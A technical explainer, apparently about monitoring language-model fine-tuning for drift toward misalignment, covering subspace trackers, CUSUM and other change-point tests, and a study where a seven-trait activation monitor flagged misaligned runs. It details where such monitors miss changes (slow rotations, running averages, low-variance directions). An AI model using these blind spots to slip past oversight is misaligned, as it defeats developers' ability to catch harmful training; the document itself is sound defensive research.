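| Misaligned persona | Good across datasets, from one starting model | Indirect: early vectors still steer the finished model | Good after calibration | Strong, from one starting model |
| Honesty or belief | Partial: misses sycophantic lies unless trained on them | Depends on the model: AUROC of 0.84 falls to between 0.65 and 0.83 | Partial: matches stated beliefs overall, not in detail | Moderate |
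| Sycophancy | Good at six checkpoints | Not assessed | Not assessed for sycophancy itself; weak predictor of emergent misalignment | Mixed |
| Power-seeking | Weakest of seven traits | Not assessed | Not assessed for power-seeking itself; weak predictor of emergent misalignment | Known only as an average over seven traits |
| Corrigibility | Fair | Not assessed | Not assessed for corrigibility itself; helps predict emergent misalignment | Known only as an average over seven traits |
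| Reward hacking | Partial: probes work on new tasks | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Awareness of being tested | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

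## How do subspace-tracking algorithms follow directions that move?

Most behaviour directions rotate at least a little as training changes the weights. A developer can re-extract them at every checkpoint or use subspace tracking, which keeps a running estimate of the few directions that account for most of the variation in the activations and adjusts that estimate slightly with each new observation. Engineers developed these methods for applications such as radar and sonar, where data arrive continuously and the directions of interest move.

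### From a fixed batch to a stream

Subspace tracking builds on principal component analysis (PCA). Take n activations with p coordinates each and subtract their average. PCA finds the r perpendicular unit vectors that best summarise what remains. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix U, then UUᵀx is the part of x that lies in the subspace they span, and PCA chooses U to make the leftover parts as small as possible:

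minimise ‖x₁ − UUᵀx₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ − UUᵀxₙ‖²

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of x is the sum of the squared lengths of the part inside the subspace and the leftover, so minimising the leftover maximises the variance inside the subspace. The best U consists of the r leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. PCA uses no labels, so it does not select directions for their relevance to behaviour.

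Batch PCA is poorly suited to streaming data. For activations with p coordinates, the covariance matrix has p² entries. When p is 4,096, that is nearly 17 million numbers per layer, compared with 32,768 for a basis of eight directions. PCA also weights all observations equally, so after 10,000 activations from the old model and 1,000 from the new one, the result still mostly describes the old model. *Streaming PCA and Subspace Tracking* (Balzano, Chi and Lu, 2018) surveys algorithms that use each observation once, discard it, and need memory proportional to p rather than p².

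### One step of Oja's rule

The best known of these algorithms is a rule that Erkki Oja proposed in 1982. When a new activation x arrives, it takes three steps:

1. Project: compute the coefficients w = Uᵀx, which give the position of x within the current subspace.
2. Update: replace U with U + ηxwᵀ, which pulls each direction towards x in proportion to its coefficient. The step size η is a small positive number.
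3. Re-orthonormalise: make the columns perpendicular again and rescale them to length 1.

Suppose we track one direction in two dimensions. The current estimate is u = (1, 0), the step size is 0.1, and the next activation is x = (2, 1), which lies 26.6 degrees away from u. The coefficient is w = 2. The update gives (1, 0) + 0.1 × 2 × (2, 1) = (1.4, 0.2), which rescales to (0.990, 0.141), so the estimate has turned by 8.1 degrees. A second copy of the same activation would bring the total to 14.0 degrees. With a step size of 1, the first copy would have turned the estimate by 21.8 degrees, and with a step size of 0.01 it would have turned it by 1.1 degrees.

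If x had been (0, 5), the coefficient would have been zero and the estimate would not have moved at all, even though x is large. Oja's rule can learn a perpendicular direction only after noise has tilted the estimate towards it. Whether that tilt grows depends on variance. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances v₁ and v₂, an average update multiplies the tangent of the estimate's angle by

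(1 + ηv₂) / (1 + ηv₁)

With v₁ = 10, v₂ = 1 and η = 0.01, the factor is 0.92, so each update shrinks any tilt by about 8%. If training triples v₂ to 3, the factor is 0.94 and the tilt still shrinks. The estimate starts moving toward the second coordinate only when v₂ exceeds v₁.

### Forgetting factors and missing entries

Oja's rule applies the same step size to every direction. Projection approximation subspace tracking (PAST), which Balzano and colleagues also describe, instead solves a least-squares problem in which old observations gradually lose weight:

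minimise the sum over s ≤ t of λᵗ⁻ˢ ‖xₛ − Uwₛ‖²

The forgetting factor λ is slightly below 1. PAST computes each wₛ only once, when xₛ arrives. This makes the problem an ordinary regression, so a standard method called recursive least squares can update the answer without revisiting old data.

For a single direction, PAST keeps a running total E of squared coefficients. Each observation changes E to λE + w², then moves u by (x − uw)w/E. In the example above, the leftover part x − uw is (0, 1). Take λ = 0.99 and suppose every coefficient so far has been about 2. After five observations, E is about 20, so the new activation turns the estimate by about 6 degrees. After several hundred, E levels off at 400, and the same activation turns it by only 0.3 degrees. PAST therefore adapts quickly at first and slows down on its own, but it never stops adapting, because E stops growing. With several directions,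 E becomes a small matrix, and directions with a lot of accumulated evidence move less than those with little.

Other trackers handle observations with missing entries, which would help a developer who records only some coordinates to save storage. Filling the gaps with zeros biases the estimate. Suppose the current direction is (0.6, 0.8) and we observe only the first coordinate, which is 3. Zero-filling gives (3, 0), which pulls the estimate towards the first axis. *PETRELS* (2012), an extension of PAST, first fits the coefficient to the observed entry, which gives 3/0.6 = 5 and implies a missing value of 4. It then updates only the rows of U with observed entries. GROUSE, an older, related algorithm, fits the coefficients in the same way but then rotates the subspace towards the part of the observed entries that the fit leaves unexplained. According to *Provable Subspace Tracking from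 Missing Data and Matrix Completion* (2018), PETRELS is slower than GROUSE but much more accurate in experiments.

A simpler method fills in missing values using the previous subspace, then runs PCA on the completed batch. Narayanamurthy, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Federated Over-Air Subspace Tracking from Incomplete and Corrupted Data*, show that this works better than a fresh PCA on each incomplete batch if the subspace changes slowly. Their guarantee assumes that no principal angle between the subspaces of successive batches exceeds about 6 degrees. An overseer should be wary of this kind of filling because it makes the filled values agree with the old subspace, so it would miss a change confined to unrecorded coordinates.

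### Short memory or long memory

Every tracker has a setting that determines how long old data affect its estimate. In *A Hebbian/Anti-Hebbian Neural Network for Linear Subspace Learning*, Pehlevan, Hu and Chklovskii (2015) showed the effect of this setting by simulating 2,500 observations from one distribution, then 2,500 from another with a different principal subspace. They ran their tracker with memories of about 50, 100, 200 and 500 observations. Before the switch, longer memories gave lower errors. After it, the error jumped at all four settings, and recovery took longer with longer memories.

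For Oja's rule, the trade-off has a formula. Suppose each activation is a signal of variance 1 along one direction plus independent noise of variance σ² in every coordinate, and write the step size as η = c/p. From the equation that Balzano and colleagues give for high dimensions, the angle θ between the estimate and the true direction settles at

cos²θ = (1 − cσ⁴/2) / (1 + cσ²/2)

The same equation gives the time to recover from a change. In the table, σ² = 1, p = 4,096, and the true direction suddenly turns by 60 degrees. Recovery means that cos²θ is back to 90% of its settled value.

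| Step size c | Settled error | Observations needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6° | 680,000 |
| 0.1 | 18° | 71,000 |
| 1 | 55° | 13,500 |

At c = 2 the estimate carries no information about the true direction. A fine-tuning batch of 32 texts with 512 tokens each supplies 16,384 activations per layer, so recovery would take about 41 training steps at the smallest step size and 4 at the middle one. Real delays would be longer, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. No setting gives both a small error and a quick response. The error that remains after the estimate settles looks like rotation even when the model is not changing.

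Textbook versions of Oja's rule shrink the step size over time, which helps the estimate converge if the data come from a fixed distribution. Balzano and colleagues recommend a small constant step size when the subspace moves.

### Why the tracker needs a frozen reference

An overseer wants to know that a target moved, whereas an engineer following it wants the tracker to catch up. Once a tracker has fully adapted to a harmful change, its residual error returns to normal and its successive estimates agree again, so its current state no longer shows that a change occurred.

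Comparing each estimate only with the previous one also misses slow change. Suppose the direction turns by 1 degree per step for 90 steps. It ends up perpendicular to where it started if every turn is in the same plane and goes the same way, but only about 9 degrees away if every turn is in a random new direction among thousands of dimensions, because the cosines multiply. The step-to-step readings are identical in the two cases. A developer therefore also needs to keep a copy of the original subspace, measure the distance to it, and use a change-point test to check whether that distance has grown by more than noise would explain.

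The original average activation also needs to be frozen. If the tracker subtracts a running average instead, it gradually removes any uniform shift along a behaviour direction, which is the shift that projection drift measures. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses a frozen reference but has a similar problem. It subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, then subtracts the average difference, which removes any shift shared by all tokens. It then finds the main directions of what remains, keeping enough of them to explain 90% of the variance, up to a limit of 50.

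A frozen subspace eventually becomes a poor description of the model. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studied the unembedding matrix, which converts a model's final activations into scores for the next token, across the pretraining of several open models. A single 256-dimensional subspace fitted jointly to 45 checkpoints of Pythia-160M explained only 41% of the variance. The dominant subspaces of the Pythia models moved most between steps 128 and 512, early in training. These results concern weights rather than activations, but they suggest that a frozen subspace is better suited to fine-tuning than to pretraining.

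### OASIS and Ori: trackers inside training

Two systems from 2026 already run subspace trackers during language-model training, but they do so to save memory. *OASIS* (Choudhary, Saxena and Roy, 2026) compresses the activations that must be stored to compute weight updates. It applies Oja's rule to each batch's covariance matrix and divides the step size by the matrix's magnitude, so that layers with large activations don't become unstable. In fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, *OASIS* reached 39.1% accuracy with 32 tracked directions and 48 GB of peak memory. Ordinary full fine-tuning reached 39.4% with 95 GB.

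They measure drift between successive steps as

drift = √(1 − ‖UₜᵀUₜ₋₁‖² / r)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This equals the root mean square of the sines of the principal angles, so it runs from 0 for identical subspaces to 1 for perpendicular ones. Averaging over directions hides detail. If one of 32 directions is completely replaced and the others stay put, the drift is 0.18, the same as if all 32 had turned by 10 degrees.

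The drift stayed above zero throughout fine-tuning on GSM8K. When Choudhary and colleagues pretrained two small Llama models, the drift fell at first and then settled above zero. They conclude that the activation subspace never stops evolving. An alarm that goes off whenever the subspace moves would therefore go off constantly, even in harmless training. But the measurements probably overstate the movement, because each step uses a different batch of text and a tracker with a fixed step size keeps fluctuating even if the model does not change. Running the same tracker with the weights frozen would show how much of the drift is sampling noise.

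OASIS also outperformed a version that periodically recomputed the subspace by PCA, at every interval and number of directions tested. The comparison measured the fine-tuned model's accuracy, and the periodic version relied on noisy single batches. A monitor that runs the same few hundred prompts at every checkpoint avoids much of that noise, so the result doesn't show that tracking would beat recomputation for oversight. Accuracy peaked at a subspace learning rate of about 0.1 and was worse at smaller and larger values, which confirms the trade-off above.

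Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ori*, track the gradient rather than the activations. The gradient is the direction in which each training step would change the weights. They measure the overlap between two subspaces as the average squared cosine of their principal angles, which equals 1 minus the square of the OASIS drift. When they pretrained a Llama model with 60 million parameters, the overlap between subspaces 10 steps apart settled between 0.55 and 0.75. This corresponds to typical angles of 30 to 42 degrees, although they call the drift slow. The overlap also depends on how many directions one tracks. Two random subspaces of r directions in a p-dimensional layer have an expected overlap of r/p, so in a layer with 256 dimensions it is 0.03 for 8 directions and 0.5 for 128. Luo and colleagues therefore simulated a random baseline for each subspace size and found the real overlap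 significantly higher.

Ori updates its basis every 20 steps, starting from the previous one. Longer intervals gave worse models, especially with only 8 directions. Restarting from a random basis worked much worse than reusing the old one, but reusing the old one with 1% random noise mixed in worked best, possibly because the noise gives the tracker some overlap with new directions, which are otherwise hard to find with Oja's rule.

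Training with Ori was only slightly slower than with the standard Adam optimiser. On a model with 1 billion parameters and 128 tracked directions, a training step took 12.72 seconds with Ori and 12.60 with Adam, a difference of 0.9%. GaLore, an earlier method that recomputes its subspace from scratch every 200 steps, took 12.97 seconds. These figures compare whole optimisers, and Ori saves some work elsewhere by storing less, so they don't show how much time the tracking itself takes. Choudhary and colleagues report memory rather than running time.

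### High variance is not the same as relevance to safety

Both systems can ignore low-variance directions because losing them does little harm to training, but an overseer can't assume they are unimportant. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one principal component accounts for 91 to 93% of the activation variance in layers 3 to 7 of Pythia-160M. At layer 3, the second accounts for 0.8%. A tracker with one direction would switch to that second component only if its variance grew more than a hundredfold, or if the average activation moved along it by more than ten standard deviations. A frozen projection would register a shift of one standard deviation immediately.

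Larger subspaces capture more, but most of the variance still has little to do with character or values. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified the main directions along which three models' activations vary as the models play different characters. Together, these directions explained 19 to 34% of the variance on ordinary chat responses, and the rest probably reflects content and syntax. A single trait would presumably explain less. PCA also did worse than most alternatives at detecting concepts and steering models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research.

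Subspace-tracking algorithms may also miss rare behaviours. Luo and colleagues warn that the leading gradient directions may come from the most common kinds of training data and suppress rare but important signals. They also cite evidence that different kinds of data seldom conflict during pretraining, so the problem may be milder than this warning suggests. But the signal from a few hundred harmful examples in a large, mostly harmless dataset could still be lost.

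Changing the tracker's input helps. A developer can rescale the activations; in Pythia-160M, the model's own final normalisation cuts the first component's share from 64% to 6%. A developer can also feed the tracker differences between paired prompts, like those used to extract behaviour directions, but anyone with such pairs can simply recompute the difference of means at each checkpoint. Frozen directions and a fixed set of prompts are therefore the better starting point for behaviours that the developer can name in advance. Tracking is more useful for monitoring the training stream at every step without labels.

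## How does a change-point test decide that something has changed?

A frozen direction and a fixed set of prompts give one reading per checkpoint. These readings vary even when training is harmless, so a monitor needs a rule for when a rise is large enough, or has lasted long enough, to justify an alarm. Change-point detection provides such rules, and statisticians developed the best known of them for quality control in factories.

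### False alarms against delay

A rule is judged by its average run length and its detection delay. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. *Sequential Subspace Changepoint Detection* (Xie, Xie and Moustakides, 2018) measures the delay in the worst case, where the timing of the change and the data before it make the delay as long as possible.

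The simplest rule tests each reading separately. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of readings in harmless training, and let z = (x − μ)/σ for each reading x. Assume for now that the z values are independent and follow a Gaussian distribution. If the alarm goes off when z exceeds 3, a harmless reading triggers it with probability 0.00135, so the average run length is 741 readings. Suppose training then raises every reading by one standard deviation. Each reading now triggers the alarm with probability 0.023, so the average delay is 44 readings. Lowering the threshold to 2 cuts the delay to about 6 readings but also cuts the average run length to 44. Because the same threshold determines both numbers, a developer can shorten the delay only by accepting more frequent false alarms.

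A better rule improves this tradeoff. A small, lasting shift affects every later reading, and a rule that tests each reading separately discards most of that evidence.

### A CUSUM by hand

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds the evidence up:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

The sum starts at zero. The lecture notes *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explain why it differs from a plain running total in two ways. A plain total wanders further from zero even when nothing has changed. Subtracting the allowance k from each reading steadily pulls the sum down, and only a shift larger than k can overcome that pull. Resetting negative sums to zero prevents a long quiet period from pushing the sum so far below zero that a later change would be hidden.

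The table shows the test applied to 12 invented readings, with k = 0.5 and h = 4. The mean rises from 0 to about 1 after the fifth reading.

| Reading | z | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 11 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 4.6: alarm |

The alarm comes on the seventh reading after the change, although no single reading exceeds 1.9. The usual estimate of when the change happened is the first reading after the sum was last at zero, which is reading 6 in the table. A developer could use this estimate to decide which checkpoint to go back to.

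An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which Bourazas gives, turns k and h into an average run length:

run length ≈ (exp(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166

With k = 0.5 and h = 4, b is 5.166 and the formula gives about one false alarm every 338 readings. Replacing k with k − δ gives the delay in detecting a shift of δ standard deviations, which is 8.3 readings for a shift of one. Raising h to 5 reduces false alarms to about one every 938 readings and increases the delay to 10.3. These approximations are close to the computed values in SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999), a software manual, which lists 335 and 8.4 for h = 4, and 931 and 10.4 for h = 5.

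Accumulating evidence helps because, according to the formula, raising h by 1 adds about two readings to the delay but multiplies the run length by nearly 3. At h = 5, the CUSUM has a longer run length than the single-reading rule with a threshold of 3, and it detects a one-standard-deviation shift in 10 readings instead of 44.

The best k is half the shift one wants to detect. Bourazas cites George Moustakides's proof that, with this choice, no other test with the same run length has a shorter delay for that shift. Smaller shifts take longer to detect. For k = 0.5 and h = 5, the SAS manual gives a delay of 38 readings for a shift of half a standard deviation and 142 for a quarter.

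### Thirteen checkpoints

These figures come from a field where readings arrive indefinitely, but fine-tuning runs are short. Nghiem and colleagues measured 13 checkpoints per run, one every 10 training steps. At h = 4, a run length of 340 readings would mean one false alarm in about 26 harmless runs, or a chance of less than 4% per run.

The delay is the bigger problem. A one-standard-deviation shift after the seventh checkpoint leaves six readings, fewer than the average delay of eight, so the run would often end before the alarm. Lowering h to 3 shortens the delay to 6.4 readings but causes a false alarm in up to 11% of harmless runs. Another option is a head start, in which the sum starts at h/2 instead of zero. This speeds up detection if the change is present from the beginning. For a test that detects shifts in both directions with h = 5, SigmaXL, a vendor of statistical software,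 reports that the delay falls from 10.4 to 6.4 readings, with a run length of 430.

Developers could also measure at every step, which would give 10 times as many readings. But neighbouring readings would be much more alike, and the calculations above assume that readings are independent.

### When the size of the shift is unknown

CUSUM is a likelihood-ratio test. The likelihood ratio of a reading is its probability density if the change has happened, divided by its density if it has not. For Gaussian readings and a shift of δ, the logarithm of this ratio is δ(z − δ/2), which is why k should be δ/2. With δ = 1, S_t is the sum of the log-likelihood ratios from whichever starting point makes that sum largest.

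A developer rarely knows δ in advance. The generalised likelihood-ratio test estimates it separately for each possible starting point j, using the average of the readings since then. For Gaussian readings the statistic is

G_t = the largest value over j of (z_j + … + z_t)² / (2(t − j + 1))

In the worked example, the best starting point at reading 12 is reading 6. The seven readings from 6 to 12 add up to 8.1, so the estimated shift is 1.16 and G is 4.69. The CUSUM, which was set to the right shift in advance, reached 4.6. The more flexible test needs a somewhat higher threshold for the same run length, because it tries many sizes of shift and one of them may fit the noise.

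This test needs more computation as data arrive, because the change could have started at any past reading, so engineers often limit the search to a recent window. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) uses such a window only to estimate the shift, then puts the estimate into the ordinary CUSUM update. With 13 checkpoints, the test needs so little computation that a developer can search them all.

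*Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen, 2020) treats the mean and variance as unknown both before and after the change. Its test fits one Gaussian to a whole window of scores, then fits separate Gaussians before and after each possible change, and raises an alarm if a split fits much better than the single Gaussian. The test limits the total probability of a false alarm rather than controlling the run length, which suits a training run because training ends. Each successive window gets a slightly smaller share of that total. With the default setting and a total of 5%, the first window gets 0.05%.

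The test was originally designed to detect when a stream of training data switches to a new task. An old checkpoint scores the incoming data, and because its weights are frozen, the scores are independent as long as the data are. A drift monitor instead keeps the prompts fixed while the weights change, so its scores lose that independence.

### Tests for a change of subspace

The tests described so far each monitor a single number. Xie and colleagues study changes in which a new direction of variation appears in k-dimensional data (this k is not the CUSUM allowance). Before the change, the observations are noise with variance σ² in every direction. Afterwards, the variance along an unknown direction u rises to σ²(1 + ρ), where ρ is the signal-to-noise ratio.

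If u and ρ were known, the best test would be a CUSUM on squared projections:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1)) + (u·x_t)² − σ²(1 + 1/ρ) log(1 + ρ)

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 1, the subtracted term is 1.39. The squared projection averages 1 before the change and 2 after it, so the sum tends to fall before the change and rise after it.

Because u is normally unknown, Xie and colleagues compare two substitutes. The largest-eigenvalue test keeps a sliding window of w observations and raises an alarm when the variance along the window's most variable direction passes a threshold. Even in pure noise, with 10 coordinates and a window of 200, the variance along that direction is about 1.5, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. In simulations, a run length of 5,000 required a threshold of 1.63. The paper's formula gives 1.70, so a developer who relied on it would get fewer false alarms than planned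 but slower detection. Xie and colleagues prove only a lower bound on the detection delay, so the actual delay may be longer.

Subspace-CUSUM estimates u from the w observations that follow x_t, then uses the estimate in the CUSUM. Estimating from later data keeps the estimate independent of x_t, but every alarm comes w observations late. The subtracted term has to lie between the average squared projections before and after the change, and such a value exists only if

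w > (k − 1)(1 + ρ)/ρ²

In simulations with five coordinates, Subspace-CUSUM detected the change faster than the largest-eigenvalue test at every run length, but more slowly than the ideal CUSUM. Xie and colleagues set its threshold by simulation and left a proof of its optimality to later work.

For seven trait readings with ρ = 1, the window condition requires more than 12 observations, which would take up a whole run of 13 checkpoints. These tests are better suited to the stream of activations from training batches, where observations are plentiful.

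Even there, small rotations are hard to detect. When a known direction rotates by an angle φ, the paper's method removes the old direction and tests what is left, which contains only a fraction sin²φ of the original signal. With 4,096 coordinates and an original ρ of 1, detecting a rotation of 35 degrees requires a window of about 50,000 activations, or three training steps at the batch size used earlier. Detecting a rotation of 10 degrees requires 4.6 million, or about 280 steps. Both figures assume that activations are independent and have equal noise in every direction, and real activations satisfy neither assumption.

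An older subspace CUSUM needs ample data from before the change and can handle only one change, according to *Online Structural Change-point Detection of High-dimensional Streaming Data* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020).

### Guarantees without independence

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed tests whose run-length guarantee needs neither Gaussian nor independent readings. They rest on e-values, which are non-negative scores with an average of at most 1 when nothing has changed. A likelihood ratio is one example. If L_t is the score of the latest reading, one version of the test is

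M_t = L_t × (M_(t−1) + 1), with an alarm when M_t reaches 1/α

The average run length is then at least 1/α. This follows from a betting argument. Before each reading, a new gambler stakes one unit on a change having just begun, and earlier gamblers stake everything they have. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair at best, so the gamblers' expected total wealth cannot exceed the number of new units staked, which is one per reading. The alarm goes off only once their wealth reaches 1/α, so on average at least 1/α readings must have passed by then.

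A CUSUM version, with max(M_(t−1), 1) in place of M_(t−1) + 1, has the same guarantee, but the guarantee makes detection slower. On the independent Gaussian readings above, guaranteeing a run length of 340 means setting h = 5.8. The delay for a one-standard-deviation shift is then 12 readings instead of 8, and the true run length is about 2,200.

The advantage appears when the distribution is unknown. Suppose every reading lies between 0 and 1, and that in harmless training the expected value of the next reading never exceeds 0.2, whatever came before. Then 1 + 2(x − 0.2) is a valid e-value. Each reading of 0.6 would multiply the gamblers' wealth by 1.8, and the ninth in a row would trigger an alarm set at 340. The survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes such tests as the first with provable control of run length for many problems of this kind.

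But the developer still has to define "no change". If harmless training pushes the expected reading above 0.2, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Training breaks the assumptions

A standard change-point test assumes that readings vary around a fixed level until a change occurs, but fine-tuning moves the model from the first step. Suppose harmless training raises the reading by a quarter of a standard deviation per checkpoint. Even without noise, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 raises an alarm at the eighth checkpoint. The alarm is correct that the readings changed, but it doesn't show whether they changed more than they should have, which is what the developer wanted to know.

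Most of the theory does not cover benign drift. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) lets the data's distribution keep changing after the change point but assumes a known, stationary distribution before it. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (2019) comes closer, because it allows a harmless change before or after the one that matters. However, it models the harmless change as a single switch between two fixed distributions, while benign drift in training can continue for many steps.

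Successive checkpoints are also correlated. Bourazas shows that if half of each reading's deviation carries over to the next, a CUSUM with a nominal run length of 200 has a real run length of 38. The standard remedy is to predict each reading from the one before and test the prediction errors, which are roughly independent. This weakens the signal, because after the first shifted reading the prediction already includes half of the shift. A shift of one standard deviation in the readings becomes 0.58 standard deviations of the prediction errors, and the delay at h = 4 rises from 8 readings to about 21. If 90% of the deviation carries over, the same shift becomes only 0.23 standard deviations.

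Estimating σ is also difficult. It should measure how much readings vary between harmless runs that differ in their data, random seed or order of examples, and a developer can learn this only by training several such runs. Measuring one checkpoint repeatedly shows no variation, because the same prompts and weights always give the same reading.

### Repairing the baseline

One repair is to compare each checkpoint with harmless runs at the same step:

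z_t = (x_t − μ_t)/σ_t

where μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of those runs at step t. The harmless runs should resemble the monitored one as closely as possible. For a dataset of reckless sports advice, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to every prompt, then trained each model separately on the reckless and the safe answers. In Llama, the safe version moved the seven trait readings 72% as far as the reckless one, so a baseline of zero drift would have been badly wrong. They used these pairs to test a finished monitor, but the same design could supply a baseline.

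Three harmless runs per model, as in that experiment, are too few to estimate σ_t reliably. A harmless reading would exceed three estimated standard deviations about 6% of the time instead of 0.1%. With 20 runs, this would happen about 0.4% of the time.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove the correlation either. A harmless run that drifts unusually far may stay above average throughout, so a CUSUM keeps adding the same excess at every checkpoint. In the extreme case where z is constant within a run, 21% of harmless runs would trigger an alarm within 13 checkpoints at h = 4, compared with less than 4% if readings were independent.

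The developer can avoid this by setting h from whole runs. They apply the CUSUM to n further harmless runs, record the highest value each one reaches, and set h to the largest. If the next run is also harmless and comparable, each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the chance of a false alarm is 1/(n + 1). That is 5% with nineteen runs and 25% with three, however strongly the checkpoints are correlated.

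Where that many runs are impractical, a model of how drift depends on the training step can replace them. For runs of 626 steps, Nghiem and colleagues trained a classifier on drift along the main axis, the step number, and drift divided by step. They included a long harmless run in the calibration data. An alarm based on drift alone had flagged about 69% of the checkpoints in a different harmless run, and adding the step reduced this to at most 2.8%. Such a model is specific to the training method it was fitted on. In the same study, drift built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off within 10 steps of full fine-tuning, so the same drift at step 10 means different things for the two methods.

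The third repair is to test the increments x_t − x_(t−1) instead of the readings. A CUSUM on increments raises an alarm when the reading has risen faster than an allowed rate since some earlier checkpoint. This suits harmful drift that builds gradually, because the excess appears in many increments, whereas a sudden jump appears in only one. With readings every 10 steps, full fine-tuning would put nearly all its drift into the first increment, leaving almost nothing for the test to accumulate afterwards. If harmless drift slows down during the run, the allowed rate should fall too, and measuring that slowdown again requires harmless runs.

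### What existing monitors do

No published study appears to have run a sequential change-point test on behaviour directions during training. The closest studies analysed completed series and tracked other properties. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applied PELT, an algorithm that divides a finished series into segments, to an index computed from language probes at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M. It found a change at step 256, where the average index rose from about 40 to 66. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) used CUSUM and the ruptures software package to find when a model began to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

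Existing monitors of behaviour directions apply a threshold to each checkpoint separately. Nghiem and colleagues' main monitor predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the current seven readings and flags the checkpoint if the prediction exceeds 6%.

That may be a reasonable choice, because for a shift of three standard deviations, the single-reading rule with a threshold of 3 takes two readings on average to detect the change, while a CUSUM with h = 5 takes 2.6. Accumulating evidence helps only when harmful drift is small compared with the variation between harmless runs. Nghiem and colleagues' 36 held-out runs, with drift and behaviour measured at every checkpoint, would be enough for a first comparison of the two approaches.

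## Has a monitor of this kind caught harmful fine-tuning?

Yes, a monitor of this kind has caught harmful fine-tuning in small open models that researchers misaligned on purpose. Nghiem and colleagues tested their seven-trait monitor on 36 fine-tuning runs that were not used to set it up. It raised an alarm in all 24 runs where the model became misaligned, usually at the checkpoint where the misbehaviour first crossed the danger threshold, and raised none in the other 12. This is the best evidence so far that drift monitoring can work, but the result depends heavily on which datasets were used for calibration and which for testing.

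### From 115 prompts to a predicted rate

The monitor works in four steps:

1. Before fine-tuning, extract the seven trait directions from the starting model. They stay fixed from then on.
2. At each checkpoint, run 115 neutral prompts and average the activations at the last input token, at one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the starting model's average, project the difference onto the seven directions, and divide by the length of the starting average. This gives seven numbers.
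4. Feed the seven numbers to a regressor, a model that has learned from calibration runs to predict the rate of misaligned answers. Raise an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

The prompts cover technical, ethical, emotional and casual subjects, and 15 of them pressure the model to agree with the user. None of the prompts mentions the traits. The model doesn't have to write any answers, so the monitor needs no judge once it has been calibrated.

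Extracting the directions only once makes sense if the structure that harmful training uses is already in the starting model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this for one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It extracted a subspace before any harmful training by having the model process the same text twice, attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a cautious one. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the misaligned answers may have disappeared simply because the model learned less from the data.

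### The experiment

Nghiem and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained each model on 1,000 examples from each of seven datasets and repeated every run with three random seeds.

Calibration used four datasets: insecure code, answers from an assistant told to obey every instruction, bad medical advice, and GSM8K school mathematics problems. These gave 48 runs and 624 checkpoints. The held-out datasets were risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and a number-continuation task that turned out to be harmless in these models. These gave 36 runs and 468 checkpoints.

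To measure behaviour, the researchers asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions and sampled one answer to each. GPT-4o graded every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The researchers discarded refusals, stray code and incoherent text, then counted a remaining answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30.

The danger line is 6% of the remaining answers, so five misaligned answers make a checkpoint dangerous if all 72 remain, and four are enough if between 50 and 66 remain. These small counts make the labels noisy near the line. If all 72 answers remain and are independent, a model with a true misalignment rate of 4% would be labelled dangerous about 16% of the time, and one with a true rate of 8% would be labelled safe about 31% of the time. No monitor could agree with these labels 98% of the time if many checkpoints were close to the line, so most of the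 held-out checkpoints must have been clearly safe or clearly dangerous.

When a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, regraded the stored answers from the last checkpoint of each of the 36 held-out runs, every label stayed the same. Regrading the same answers can't measure sampling noise, but the researchers also ran a second test with 140 different questions and another judge. The monitor's decisions agreed with that test on 96.4% of checkpoints. Agreement was weakest in Qwen, where the monitor missed 21% of the checkpoints that the second test marked as dangerous.

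### Results against simpler monitors

The best version of the monitor used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%), with an AUROC of 0.989. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so Nghiem and colleagues resampled whole runs to compute confidence intervals, which were 0.4 to 3.6% for misses and 0.4 to 4.4% for false alarms. The monitor detected all 24 harmful runs, but with so few runs, it could still miss up to about 12% of such runs in the long term, even if we treat the three seeds of each dataset as independent.

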